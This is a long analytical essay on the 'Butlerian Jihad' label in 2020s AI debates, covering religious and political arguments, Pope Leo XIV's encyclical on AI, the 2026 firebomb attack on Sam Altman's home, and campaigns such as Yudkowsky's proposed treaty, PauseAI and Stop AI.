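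Young accepts axes and cars, which save effort that people can spend elsewhere. He worries about tools that can do everything a large part of the population does, only better. He thinks a new technology "needs to justify itself", and points to rising mental illness, drug abuse and suicide as signs that something has gone wrong. Those trends have many possible causes, so they are weak evidence about AI.

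He hardly argues from faith. He comes closest when he says that "human beings were made to do work", which sounds like a claim about what their creator intended. His remedy is self-restraint, which means avoiding devices that replace a skill one wants to have, much as someone who wants to be fit has to exercise. His models are the Mentats, Herbert's human calculators, who are an odd choice because they commonly drink sapho, a stimulant they believe sharpens their minds.

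Restraint also does not address machines that make life-and-death decisions. A patient can give up ChatGPT and still have a hospital's software decide whether she gets a bed. She needs a rule that a doctor must make the decision and answer for it, and she can't create that rule through self-discipline.

### James Poulos against the jihad

James Poulos, Blaze Media's editor at large, rejects the whole idea in *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, which Blaze Media published. He says that people had been asking him when the real jihad was coming since his book *Human, Forever* appeared in 2021, and that some assumed he was in favour. The piece dates from between 2023 and 2025, because he wrote it after bombing data centres had become a serious topic of debate and while Yann LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist.

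Poulos starts with the destruction the Jihad causes. He quotes an account in which humanity defeats the machines by irradiating the Earth, and he calls this probably the most important detail in the story. The detail comes from the prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, but whoever invented it, a war to save humanity could destroy much of what it was supposed to save.

Poulos turns next to jihad itself. He argues that Islam's God is single and undifferentiated, and is lord of creation but does not seek a loving, familial relationship with people. He says worship of such a God must rest on submission and obedience instead of repentance and forgiveness, and that this invites believers to impose submission on others. This is the worst part of the essay. Repentance is central to Islam, and all but one of the Quran's 114 chapters open by calling God merciful. Jews also worship a single,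 undivided God, and they have not waged holy wars on the rest of the world for the past two thousand years.

Poulos's next point further undermines that theology, because he concedes that the Christian West has its own long record of crusades. He says that for about 500 years, people in the West have fought wars that seemed so important that they treated any means as sacred, killing millions with ever stronger weapons. Many people now hope that a superhuman technology will free them from this cycle, while others propose a holy war against the technology. Poulos finds that disturbing, and he is right that a holy war would repeat the pattern.

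He adds that every major advance in communications has led to another round of sacred killing. The telephone doesn't fit this claim at all. The printing press and the wars of the Reformation fit it fairly well, though those wars also had other causes. Catholic France, for example, fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden in the Thirty Years' War.

LeCun wrote that the Catholic clergy were right to fear the printing press. It weakened their hold on Europe and caused religious conflict, he said, but society made progress. Poulos calls this a terrible argument for a permissive approach to AI, and it is, because a society that survived one upheaval won't necessarily survive the next.

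Poulos sees a loss of faith as the root of the trouble. He argues that people who think Christ and the church are no match for the machines will look for salvation in violence, either by returning to a pre-Christian world or by conquering their way to a post-Christian one. He wants Christians to leave evildoers to God and purify their own hearts. He ends by asking whether a made-up jihad, in a universe where Christ never existed, can have any spiritual authority, and whether people can escape a history of total war by defining themselves through another one.

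The first question contains a mistake about *Dune*. Herbert set the novels in humanity's distant future, where religions descended from Christianity survive and the main scripture is the Orange Catholic Bible. The answer is still no, because a novel has no spiritual authority regardless of its setting. The second question is better, and it applies to non-Christians too.

His alternative is for people to press the "off" button "freely and willingly", in contrast to the nuclear "on" button. He doesn't consider this resistance, because its aim is "being for our given humanity" rather than being against the machine. The Amish already do something similar. The members of each district decide together which devices they may use, based on the effects on their community, and don't impose their rules on their neighbours.

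Choosing to abstain works for a television, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, an Amish farmer who never touches a computer will die with everyone else, because other people control the technology. Poulos contrasts free choice with holy war and leaves out the ordinary option between them, a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. Yet he recommends *On Resistance to Evil by Force*, a 1925 book in which the Russian philosopher Ivan Ilyin argues against Tolstoy that Christians may sometimes use force to stop evil. That argument would seem to permit a court order to shut down a data centre.

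The theologian Myles Werntz, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About "The Machine"*, asks what Christians should do if blowing it all up isn't the way forward. He discusses Paul Kingsnorth, the founder of Writers Against AI, who became an Orthodox Christian in 2021. Werntz explains that Kingsnorth's "machine" is a combination of ideology, wealth and power, and that technologies such as knee replacements and microwaves are not bad in themselves. On that view, wrecking a server would leave most of the machine intact.

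### "Holy war" at a conservative conference

The American right has also produced a much angrier religious case for a ban. In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke on a panel called "AI and the American Soul" at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering of nationalists and populists. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* excerpts a report in The Verge that he called for "a literal holy war" on AI developers. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reproduces the headline and opening of the same report. Later that day Miller berated Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, saying that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism.

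The phrase "holy war" was the reporter's. Miller's prepared text, which he posted as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), does not use it or mention a jihad. He called for a worldwide end to the development of superintelligence through strict regulation and treaties that governments would enforce aggressively. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatise the people building it "as betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

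Miller called superintelligence a false god and said it would offer no real love, mercy or holiness. He accused its makers of filling a hole in their souls with faith in a coming technological salvation. He also wanted development shut down "with extreme prejudice", old spy slang for killing someone.

"Apostates" is the wrong word even by Miller's own account. An apostate has abandoned a faith, but Miller says most American AI developers are atheists, and many of them presumably never had a faith. Miller is agnostic and presented the talk as an attempt to reach conservatives through their own beliefs. Kaj Sotala, who replied to the post, had hoped the talk would look for common ground but found that much of it was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI".

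Religious language may win over an audience that has ignored the technical warnings, but it also casts engineers as enemies of God, and they may still be seen that way after changing jobs. A treaty doesn't require condemning them. A government can forbid a dangerous experiment while accepting that the people who wanted to run it meant well, and it will probably need some of those people to check that nobody else is running it.

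### What Pope Leo asked for

Miller cited the new pope, Leo XIV, as someone who shared his concern. Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about how to safeguard the human person in the time of AI. He signed the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), whose title means "Magnificent Humanity", on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later.

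He signed it exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and employers in the industrial age. Leo XIII defended private property, rejected socialism, and called for fair wages and workers' associations, but he never suggested closing the factories.

Pope Leo XIV also begins with who holds power. In *How I Learned to Fear AI*, an essay for Public Books, John Plotz (2026) quotes Leo's warning that private and often transnational companies now drive the technology and have more resources than many governments, which makes it hard to direct AI toward the common good. Plotz, an English professor, had expected a knee-jerk attack on novelty from a church that once prosecuted Galileo, but he ended up comparing Leo to the best bureaucrats of the New Deal.

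Pope Leo's main demand of states is for "adequate regulatory tools capable of upholding justice" and of curbing the distorting effects of technological power. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* adds that he wants technology leaders, governments and the public to confront AI before it weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace. For developers, this means accepting outside ethical oversight. Leo addresses the letter to Catholics, other Christians and "all men and women of goodwill", and asks them for clarity of thought, responsibility and shared deliberation, but he does not forbid believers to use chatbots.

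Leo's strongest phrase is that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed". According to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he acknowledged that the phrase was forceful and said the moment required words capable of "awakening consciences". He had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons and of algorithms that deny people health care, jobs or security based on prejudiced data. His concern about algorithms is close to Young's fear of machines that decide who lives, but his answer, regulation, is more useful than Young's because it can protect a patient who never chose the software.

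Pope Leo does not ask for an end to AI research or a ban on machines that resemble a human mind. His word "disarm" could suggest a prohibition, and the Vatican has wanted one for some weapons. In June 2024, Pope Francis asked G7 leaders to work towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. But a disarmed country still exists, and Leo's call for oversight would make little sense if he wanted no AI to oversee.

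The presentation also makes it seem unlikely that Leo was calling for a war on machines. According to Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, he appeared in person, though popes usually leave such presentations to cardinals, and the AI experts attending included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Some Catholic readers deny that AI is the encyclical's main subject. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *Leo XIV contra the new Babel*, complains that social media users treat it as a document about AI with stray remarks on slavery and just war. Atienza (2026), in *What does Magnifica Humanitas say to Catholics today?*, likewise describes it as a letter about society in the time of AI. Giraud, in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, connects it with older papal traditions and, as his title suggests, considers Leo neither an anti-modernist nor a techno-optimist.

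In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, Nathan Schneider (2026) thinks a central aim of the letter is to counter the secular apocalypses that have spread in AI culture. If so, Leo was arguing against the kind of story that social media users soon put him in, an apocalyptic final war between humanity and its machines.

A papal ban might not have achieved much anyway. Catholics owe an encyclical serious attention, but as Plotz notes, this one makes no claim to infallibility. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, on pain of anathema, but Christians kept using them against each other. Paul VI condemned contraception in 1968, and most married Catholics in rich countries have ignored him. The church has more influence when it persuades governments and other movements, and a call for regulation suits that purpose better than a commandment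 because people who reject the pope's theology can still agree with it.

### How the encyclical became a meme

Catholics were using the phrase before the encyclical appeared. In May 2026 a reader commenting at The Pillar, a Catholic news site, admired a columnist's image of a "scorched earth Butlerian jihad". The same reader quoted Bishop Erik Varden, who had led Leo's Lenten retreat, as having "absolutely no hopes at all for AI" in terms of spirituality. The reader was cautiously optimistic about the coming encyclical.

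When it came out, users of Instagram and X joked that the pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva reported that they illustrated the comparison with stills of Timothée Chalamet as Paul Atreides, and pointed out that Paul lived millennia after that war. Paul leads a different jihad, which isn't about computers. Nasha Niva also used military language itself, writing that the church had declared "an intellectual war" on uncontrolled algorithms.

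By 5 June the joke had come to involve violence. In *Pope tells followers to say three Hail Marys when throwing Molotovs* (Delmenico, 2026), a fake news story on the Australian satirical site The Chaser, Leo tells the faithful to attack data centres during their daily prayers. It is obviously satire, but it depends on readers already thinking of Leo as an enemy of AI.

The meme came back in the autumn after a different statement. Leo posted on X that what separates art from a machine's output is first of all an "ontological difference" and only secondly a matter of aesthetics, and that the church wished to renew its alliance with artists (Berman, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV activates the Vault of Humanity*). A humour site for programmers ran a post about it titled *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (2026).

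Leo uses "ontological difference" to mean a difference in what the two things are, which a machine could not remove by painting better. Herbert's commandment draws a similar boundary, so the comparison was closer this time. But Leo concludes that the church should support artists, which does not require destroying image generators.

How well the meme fits Pope Leo's encyclical depends on which account of the Jihad people have in mind. If the Jihad was a war on machines, the meme is wrong. If it was a revolt against people who ruled through machines, the meme exaggerates a real similarity, because Leo also fears what a few owners can do to everyone else. DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, a Lawfare podcast, ask whether people should read the encyclical as opposing centralised power rather than technology. That seems the better reading, and it puts Leo's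 position closer to trade unionism than to a holy war on machines.

Atienza notes that the encyclical quotes *The Lord of the Rings*. The novel is not an obviously moderate choice, since its heroes have to destroy the Ring because no one, however good, can use it safely. That story would make a better argument for banning superintelligence than *Dune* does.

### McBryde's answer from the left

Charles McBryde's *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (2026) responded to the encyclical three days after it came out. McBryde writes that he had planned to ask who would declare the Butlerian Jihad, but that the pope then declared it. He mostly criticizes "chronically online Leftists" who greeted the encyclical as an anti-AI manifesto. He opens with the spring attack on Sam Altman's home and insists that the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" was never a "permission slip for vigilante violence".

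McBryde reads the Jihad as a parable about domination, "a war on technocracy, not technology". He relies mainly on the Reverend Mother Mohiam's remark that machines let other men enslave people. He notes that she has her own reasons for saying this, since her sisterhood sits near the top of the society that replaced the computers. He says the revolt ultimately brought stagnation and no liberation.

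McBryde is right about the outcome and about Mohiam's interests, but he overstates the rest. He claims the rebels were not aiming at the machines themselves, yet Herbert's glossary calls the Jihad a crusade against computers, and Leto II counts the machines among its targets. Domination helps explain why the rebels fought, but they also destroyed the computers and forbade anyone to build more.

McBryde's other main quotation, in which the Bene Gesserit leader Odrade blames "mob motivation", complicates his argument. He is wrong to say that it mirrors Mohiam's warning, because Mohiam describes people with a real grievance against their masters, while Odrade describes a crowd that has stopped thinking. A mob may start with a good grievance, but it is unlikely to distinguish carefully between technology and technocracy.

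McBryde charges that people who quote the commandment alone read Herbert the way fundamentalists read the Bible, ignoring context. He has some support in an appendix to *Dune*, where one of the scholars who compiled the Orange Catholic Bible warns that "symbols endure when their meaning is lost".

But the context changes how a reader should feel about the commandment more than what it means. People in the novels treat it as a sacred ban on thinking machines and mostly obey it. McBryde confuses the commandment's meaning with Herbert's opinion of it.

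Herbert had not given up on "Thou shalts", as McBryde claims he had. According to New Lines Magazine, Herbert admired traditional codes and made the Fremen more fanatical as Paul's reforms cut them off from their customs. On this account, people follow a prophet blindly after they stop living by their old rules. McBryde's own left, which he says has dispensed with commandments, might be vulnerable to the same thing.

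His reading is also a poor argument against vigilantism. He writes that the Jihad's target was "never the tools, but the craftsmen". Someone already inclined to violence could take that as a reason to attack executives instead of servers, which is worse. The case against attacking people doesn't depend on Herbert, and firebombing a house would be wrong even if his novels had encouraged it.

A movement may not have to follow an author's intentions. Believers try to interpret the Bible correctly because they think its author has authority over them. Nobody thinks that about the Orange Catholic Bible, so a campaigner who misreads it has misunderstood a novel but hasn't broken any obligation. The critic E. D. Hirsch distinguished a text's meaning, which he thought the author fixed, from its significance, which changes with readers' concerns. Hoel's case for a ban relies on the significance of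 Herbert's commandment. He defends it with arguments about suffering, slavery and human dignity, which would be just as good or bad if Herbert had meant the opposite.

Herbert's intention matters when someone cites *Dune* as a warning about AI. McBryde can then fairly answer that Herbert also warned about holy wars. Campaigners who only want a name can ignore this, but they may regret it, because a movement that calls itself a jihad is likely to attract some people who want a holy war.

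## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted on the chat servers of anti-AI groups as "Butlerian Jihadist", which linked a phrase previously used mostly in essays and jokes to an attempted murder case.

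Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty, and no trial or verdict had been reported by early December 2026, so accounts of what he did that night are allegations.

### The charges and the state of the case

The fullest account is FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). At 3:37 a.m., cameras filmed a man throwing the device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. At about 5 a.m., cameras filmed what appears to be the same man at OpenAI's offices. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him carrying incendiary devices and a document attacking AI and the people who run AI companies. The affidavit only had to establish probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

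SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven state counts. Eight concern the house, including two of attempted murder and one of arson of the gate. The other three concern the headquarters, the most serious being attempted arson of an occupied building. The District Attorney alleges that the defendant came from Texas with a gun, a knife and a list of targets, intending to kill a man who lived at the house and anyone else inside. Newsday (2026) reported that the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison and that officials hadn't said whether Altman was at home.

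Federal prosecutors added two charges, so some reports give a total of thirteen. The charges are attempted destruction of property by fire or explosives, which carries a sentence of five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries a maximum of ten. The "firearm" is the Molotov cocktail, because federal law classifies incendiary bombs as firearms. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials, a condition that some people have since left out.

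The main dispute in the state case is over intent, since attempted murder requires an intent to kill. Diamond Ward, Moreno-Gama's public defender, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But in the document that police say they took from Moreno-Gama, the writer states that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. If Moreno-Gama wrote that, it is hard to see the fire as vandalism. The slight damage to the gate shows that the attack failed, but it is weak evidence of what he intended.

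In May, Judge Kenneth Wine refused bail, ruling that the prosecution had clearly shown the defendant to be dangerous. According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously mentally ill but said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". The ruling concerned public safety before trial and did not decide whether the defendant is guilty.

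In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a possible helper, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative might have made it without knowing about the planned attack.

The latest hearing with a published account was on 8 July. The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyer said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No result of that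 hearing had been reported by early December.

### What he wrote and said about his reasons

The document has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", the writer gives the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. If he is going to advocate killing, he writes, "I must lead by example". Villalobos says only that the second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discusses the risk AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to take his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

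How he came to these views is better documented, because he had given an interview less than three months earlier. Reporters from Longview Investigations, who were working on a podcast series about AI called *The Last Invention*, noticed him on the server of the protest group Stop AI, where he had asked whether he would get banned for talking about violence. When one of them asked him privately what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

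He agreed to talk, and they recorded the interview in late January. He was 19, with a part-time job and classes at a community college. He described getting an iPad at about ten and arguing about politics in YouTube comments before his teens. He watched the conservative Ben Shapiro and then became a fan of Bernie Sanders before he found videos by people who warn about AI. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Connor Leahy. Their arguments made sense to him, and it worried him that the other side mostly seemed to have no good reply. He came to believe that artificial general intelligence would probably end the human race, and that people would band together to stop it if they knew what he knew.

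That expresses a hope for persuasion, but his answers about violence were evasive. When the interviewer asked whether people had to prevent extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and said, "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much of a dent. He said he disagreed with what Mangione did, then added that he found it interesting that many people had been able to excuse it.

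Moreno-Gama's reason for not killing Altman was that it would not work. In the exchanges that Longview Investigations quotes, he didn't say it would be wrong. Someone who objects to murder only on those grounds could change his mind if given a reason to think it would work, and the document contains one. Its author hopes that others will follow him, which would make one attack with limited effect the start of a campaign. In January, Moreno-Gama had doubted that this could happen. "Not too many people would do it," he said of attacks on AI's creators.

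Nobody has publicly explained what changed between January and April, which is the most important open question. The prosecution says he spent weeks planning, rented a car, got a gun and drove to California. The defence says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Ward told the bail hearing that the defendant had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report before handing it over.

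Both accounts could be true, because people with psychosis can plan. The Longview Investigations interviewer thought Moreno-Gama seemed earnest and cogent, but that was a journalist's impression from a remote conversation, formed before Moreno-Gama saw the psychiatrist. It is weak evidence of his state of mind in April.

### What the username shows

Most reports give his username as "Butlerian Jihadist", but Longview Investigations, which came across him on Stop AI's server, gives it as "Butlerian Jihad".

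The evidence suggests that *Dune* did not inspire the attack. Moreno-Gama said he feared extinction, and he said where he had learned to fear it. Herbert's characters remember their revolt as a response to enslavement and to the imitation of the human mind, so someone who took his reasons from the novels would presumably complain about those things. The passages of the document that Villalobos quotes contain no commandment and do not mention thinking machines or Herbert.

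If he had never heard of *Dune* and had called himself something else, he would still have watched the videos about extinction and had Mangione as an example of a man who became famous after a killing. It is hard to find anything in the published account of the plan that would have been different.

The name is also so common that using it reveals little about a person. Hoel used it in a headline and asked for a law, and Settecase used it to recommend shunning chatbots. McBryde, who opened his essay with this attack, denied that the phrase had ever justified vigilantism.

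Still, the choice may reflect how he liked to see himself. He picked the name of a war to use among people trying to stop AI by protest, and he asked about violence under that name. Someone who already wants to fight may like a name that makes the fight sound ancient and holy. But the private message about "Luigi-ing" executives is far better evidence of what he was considering, and messages like that are a better warning sign of another attack than an interest in *Dune*.

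### Who blamed whom

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, was among those who blamed the attack on rhetoric about AI doom. The argument is that if people hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, including their families, some will conclude that killing an executive is self-defence. On this view, someone who spreads the claim shares responsibility for that conclusion, even if he never states it.

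The campaign group PauseAI wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems, and another group, Stop AI, wants a permanent ban. Both condemned the attack and said the attacker was not one of theirs. According to Longview Investigations, PauseAI and Yudkowsky were among those who strongly condemned the attack and urged impressionable young people not to copy him.

These denials are credible on the question of membership, since anyone can join an open chat server and posting there doesn't make someone part of the group that runs it. But denying membership is a fairly weak defence for a movement that also spreads its warnings through videos, because Moreno-Gama could absorb the argument without joining. The groups' better defence is that the clearest warning sign, the remark about Mangione, went to a reporter in a private message that their moderators could not have read.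 However, everyone on Stop AI's server could see his question about getting banned.

His parents offered a third explanation, that he had been going through a mental health crisis. Ward also said that he is autistic, and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. Autism doesn't explain a firebombing. By July she was asking what society should do with people who commit such acts when they are ill, and whether it would "just jail them for forever".

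The family's account and Tan's can be partly reconciled. An illness may remove someone's restraint while the culture around him shapes what he fixates on. A man with psychosis in the 1950s might have fixated on communists. In that case, the warnings would help explain his choice of target but not why he became dangerous.

### Whether words caused the attack

Tan's accusation is that Moreno-Gama came to fear extinction after hearing the warnings, and that this fear led him to attack Altman's home. The evidence for one of these claims is much stronger than for the other.

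The first step, the influence on his beliefs, is unusually well documented. He described it himself in a recording made before he had any charges to explain away. The people he named could not reasonably deny that they influenced him.

The second step needs evidence that he would not have attacked anyone if he had not heard the warnings. Messages or notes might show that a particular speech or article persuaded him that violence was justified, and the dates might show that he began planning just after he came across it. Psychiatrists who examined him might say whether his illness would have led him to another target. Some of this evidence may be on his devices or in his medical records, and it could come out at a trial. The public record so far shows a fear with a clear origin, followed by a gap of about ten weeks before the fire.

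Critics can point to a 2023 Time article in which Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The statement is alarming, but he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, much as they might enforce one on nuclear material. The published parts of Moreno-Gama's document do not cite the article. Still, some listeners will miss the difference between arguing for state enforcement and arguing for vigilante violence.

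Mangione is at least as good a candidate for the missing influence. The warnings gave Moreno-Gama a reason to fear AI companies, but in Mangione's case he saw strangers excuse the killing of an executive. He used Mangione's first name as a verb. If words and images helped turn his fear into a plan, the jokes and fan art about an accused murderer probably deserve more blame than a lecture on machine intelligence.

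The large number of people who have heard the warnings also matters. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman himself has therefore contributed to the "rhetoric of doom", if that phrase means saying that AI might kill everyone.

Almost none of the people who believe this have attacked anybody. The belief alone therefore isn't enough to make someone violent, but it may still contribute. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Doctors established that by comparing very large numbers of smokers with non-smokers, but there have been too few attacks on AI executives for a similar comparison.

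Threats are more common. In July, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, described a surge of violent rhetoric and threats, which they traced to mounting opposition to AI. San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The report's opening mentions only one "serious attempt at harm", and it is the attack on Altman's home. (Bowling counted two attacks there, but the other belongs in the tally only if its motive was hostility to AI.)

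Even a steep rise in threats would not prove that talk of extinction caused it, because people are also angry at AI companies about jobs, art, electricity bills and their owners' wealth. Longview Investigations notes that many young people see AI as the reason they can't find work. Blaming the warnings would require evidence that the people making threats feared extinction and not unemployment.

Some anonymous users on Reddit and elsewhere also applauded the attack. They compared Moreno-Gama to Mangione, a few urged someone to finish the job, and one post said the attack "should be a nightly occurrence". Unlike a warning about AI, such posts praise a crime and call for more, and if another attack follows, they will be a much more likely cause. Even so, under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action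 and is likely to succeed. A claim that superintelligence would be fatal falls far short of that standard.

Even if evidence emerges that the warnings pushed Moreno-Gama into the attack, they could still be true. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to burst has not done wrong just because someone then assaults the dam's owner, and the people downstream still need to know about the dam. But the engineer should word the warning carefully. Calling the owner negligent is part of the warning, while calling him a traitor to the species, as Miller called AI developers in 2025, adds nothing about the dam and gives an unstable listener someone to hate. Nothing suggests that Moreno-Gama heard Miller's speech.

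Campaigners have a good practical argument against violence, which is that OpenAI would replace a dead chief executive within days and its competitors would carry on. Moreno-Gama made that argument himself in January. Telling frightened people that murder won't work evidently isn't enough, because they may think of a way to make it work, so they also need to hear that it would be wrong.

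## Campaigns to stop AI that do not rely on Dune

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings Moreno-Gama had watched, tells frightened people that violence won't work. In his spring 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that only a ban that held everywhere would help, and that only governments could enforce one. He adds that people can predict the force behind a law and avoid it by obeying, but can't do the same with a firebomb attack.

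Yudkowsky and the other main campaigners for a halt do not base their case on Herbert. They mostly cite the risk of extinction, the argument that Hoel thought had achieved little. Other people still call them Butlerian. In the podcast episode *whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, Weinberg (2026) applies that label to protests against AI and to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause.

### Yudkowsky's worldwide shutdown

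In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought it asked for too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training became more efficient. Armies would not be exempt. He might spare systems that work only on problems in biology, but he would drop that exception if it caused any trouble.

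He set no end date for the moratorium and no test for lifting it. But he said that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take half as long as the 60-odd years it had taken to reach the AI of 2023, which suggests a halt of at least 30 years.

The passage on enforcement caused most of the argument. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept "some risk of nuclear exchange". In notes he added over the next two days, he said he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate, and that he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to attack a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan, and none has.

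Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeated the demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty "shutting A.I. down". The accompanying *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* expresses the idea in numerical terms, measuring training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

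| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
| --- | --- |
| Under 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer must report it first, and inspectors may monitor or pause it |
| Over 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Over 10^23, if it is further training of a finished model | Forbidden |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit is roughly a twentieth of that. Nobody could legally train another model on GPT-4's scale, though people could keep using existing models on monitored chips.

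Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations.

A new international agency would enforce all this. Its 15-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could order a surprise inspection by majority vote, and the country concerned would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. After sanctions and other milder measures, member states could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, including in countries that never joined.

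The treaty has "unlimited duration", but the agency could change the training limits and allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology. A member may leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and other members could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence. The right to withdraw is therefore very limited, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to sign unless its leaders already share Yudkowsky's fears.

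### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI asks for similar measures in milder language. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it has since grown into a worldwide network with local chapters. PauseAI (2024) asked developers to stop training systems beyond GPT-4's level until someone works out how to make them safe and subject to democratic control. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs and new releases. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in images, could continue.

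The threshold is now out of date because companies have released many systems more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison and asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. Such a pause could become permanent under the 2024 proposal, which says that if nobody ever learns to make these systems safe, they should never be trained.

PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign an agreement to pause AI. Yudkowsky thinks a plan that needs every country's consent is impossible, so he wants a coalition willing to act against countries that refuse. PauseAI wants individual countries to start pausing immediately, though it accepts that they won't hold back for long while others keep developing AI. It was still lobbying the US Congress in April 2026, and no country had agreed to its pause by December.

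Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which is closer to Herbert's commandment than PauseAI's position is, but the two groups' best-known disagreement is about tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, expelled them for wanting to break the law in protests. Members have since demonstrated at OpenAI's offices, and someone from the group's legal team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre.

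In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, one of Stop AI's leaders, was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. As of April 2026 he was missing, and Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025. Its five current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence. A permanent ban would need the support of legislators, and Stop AI, which blocks doors in San Francisco, has no obvious way to win that support except by attracting attention.

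### From a statement to a bill

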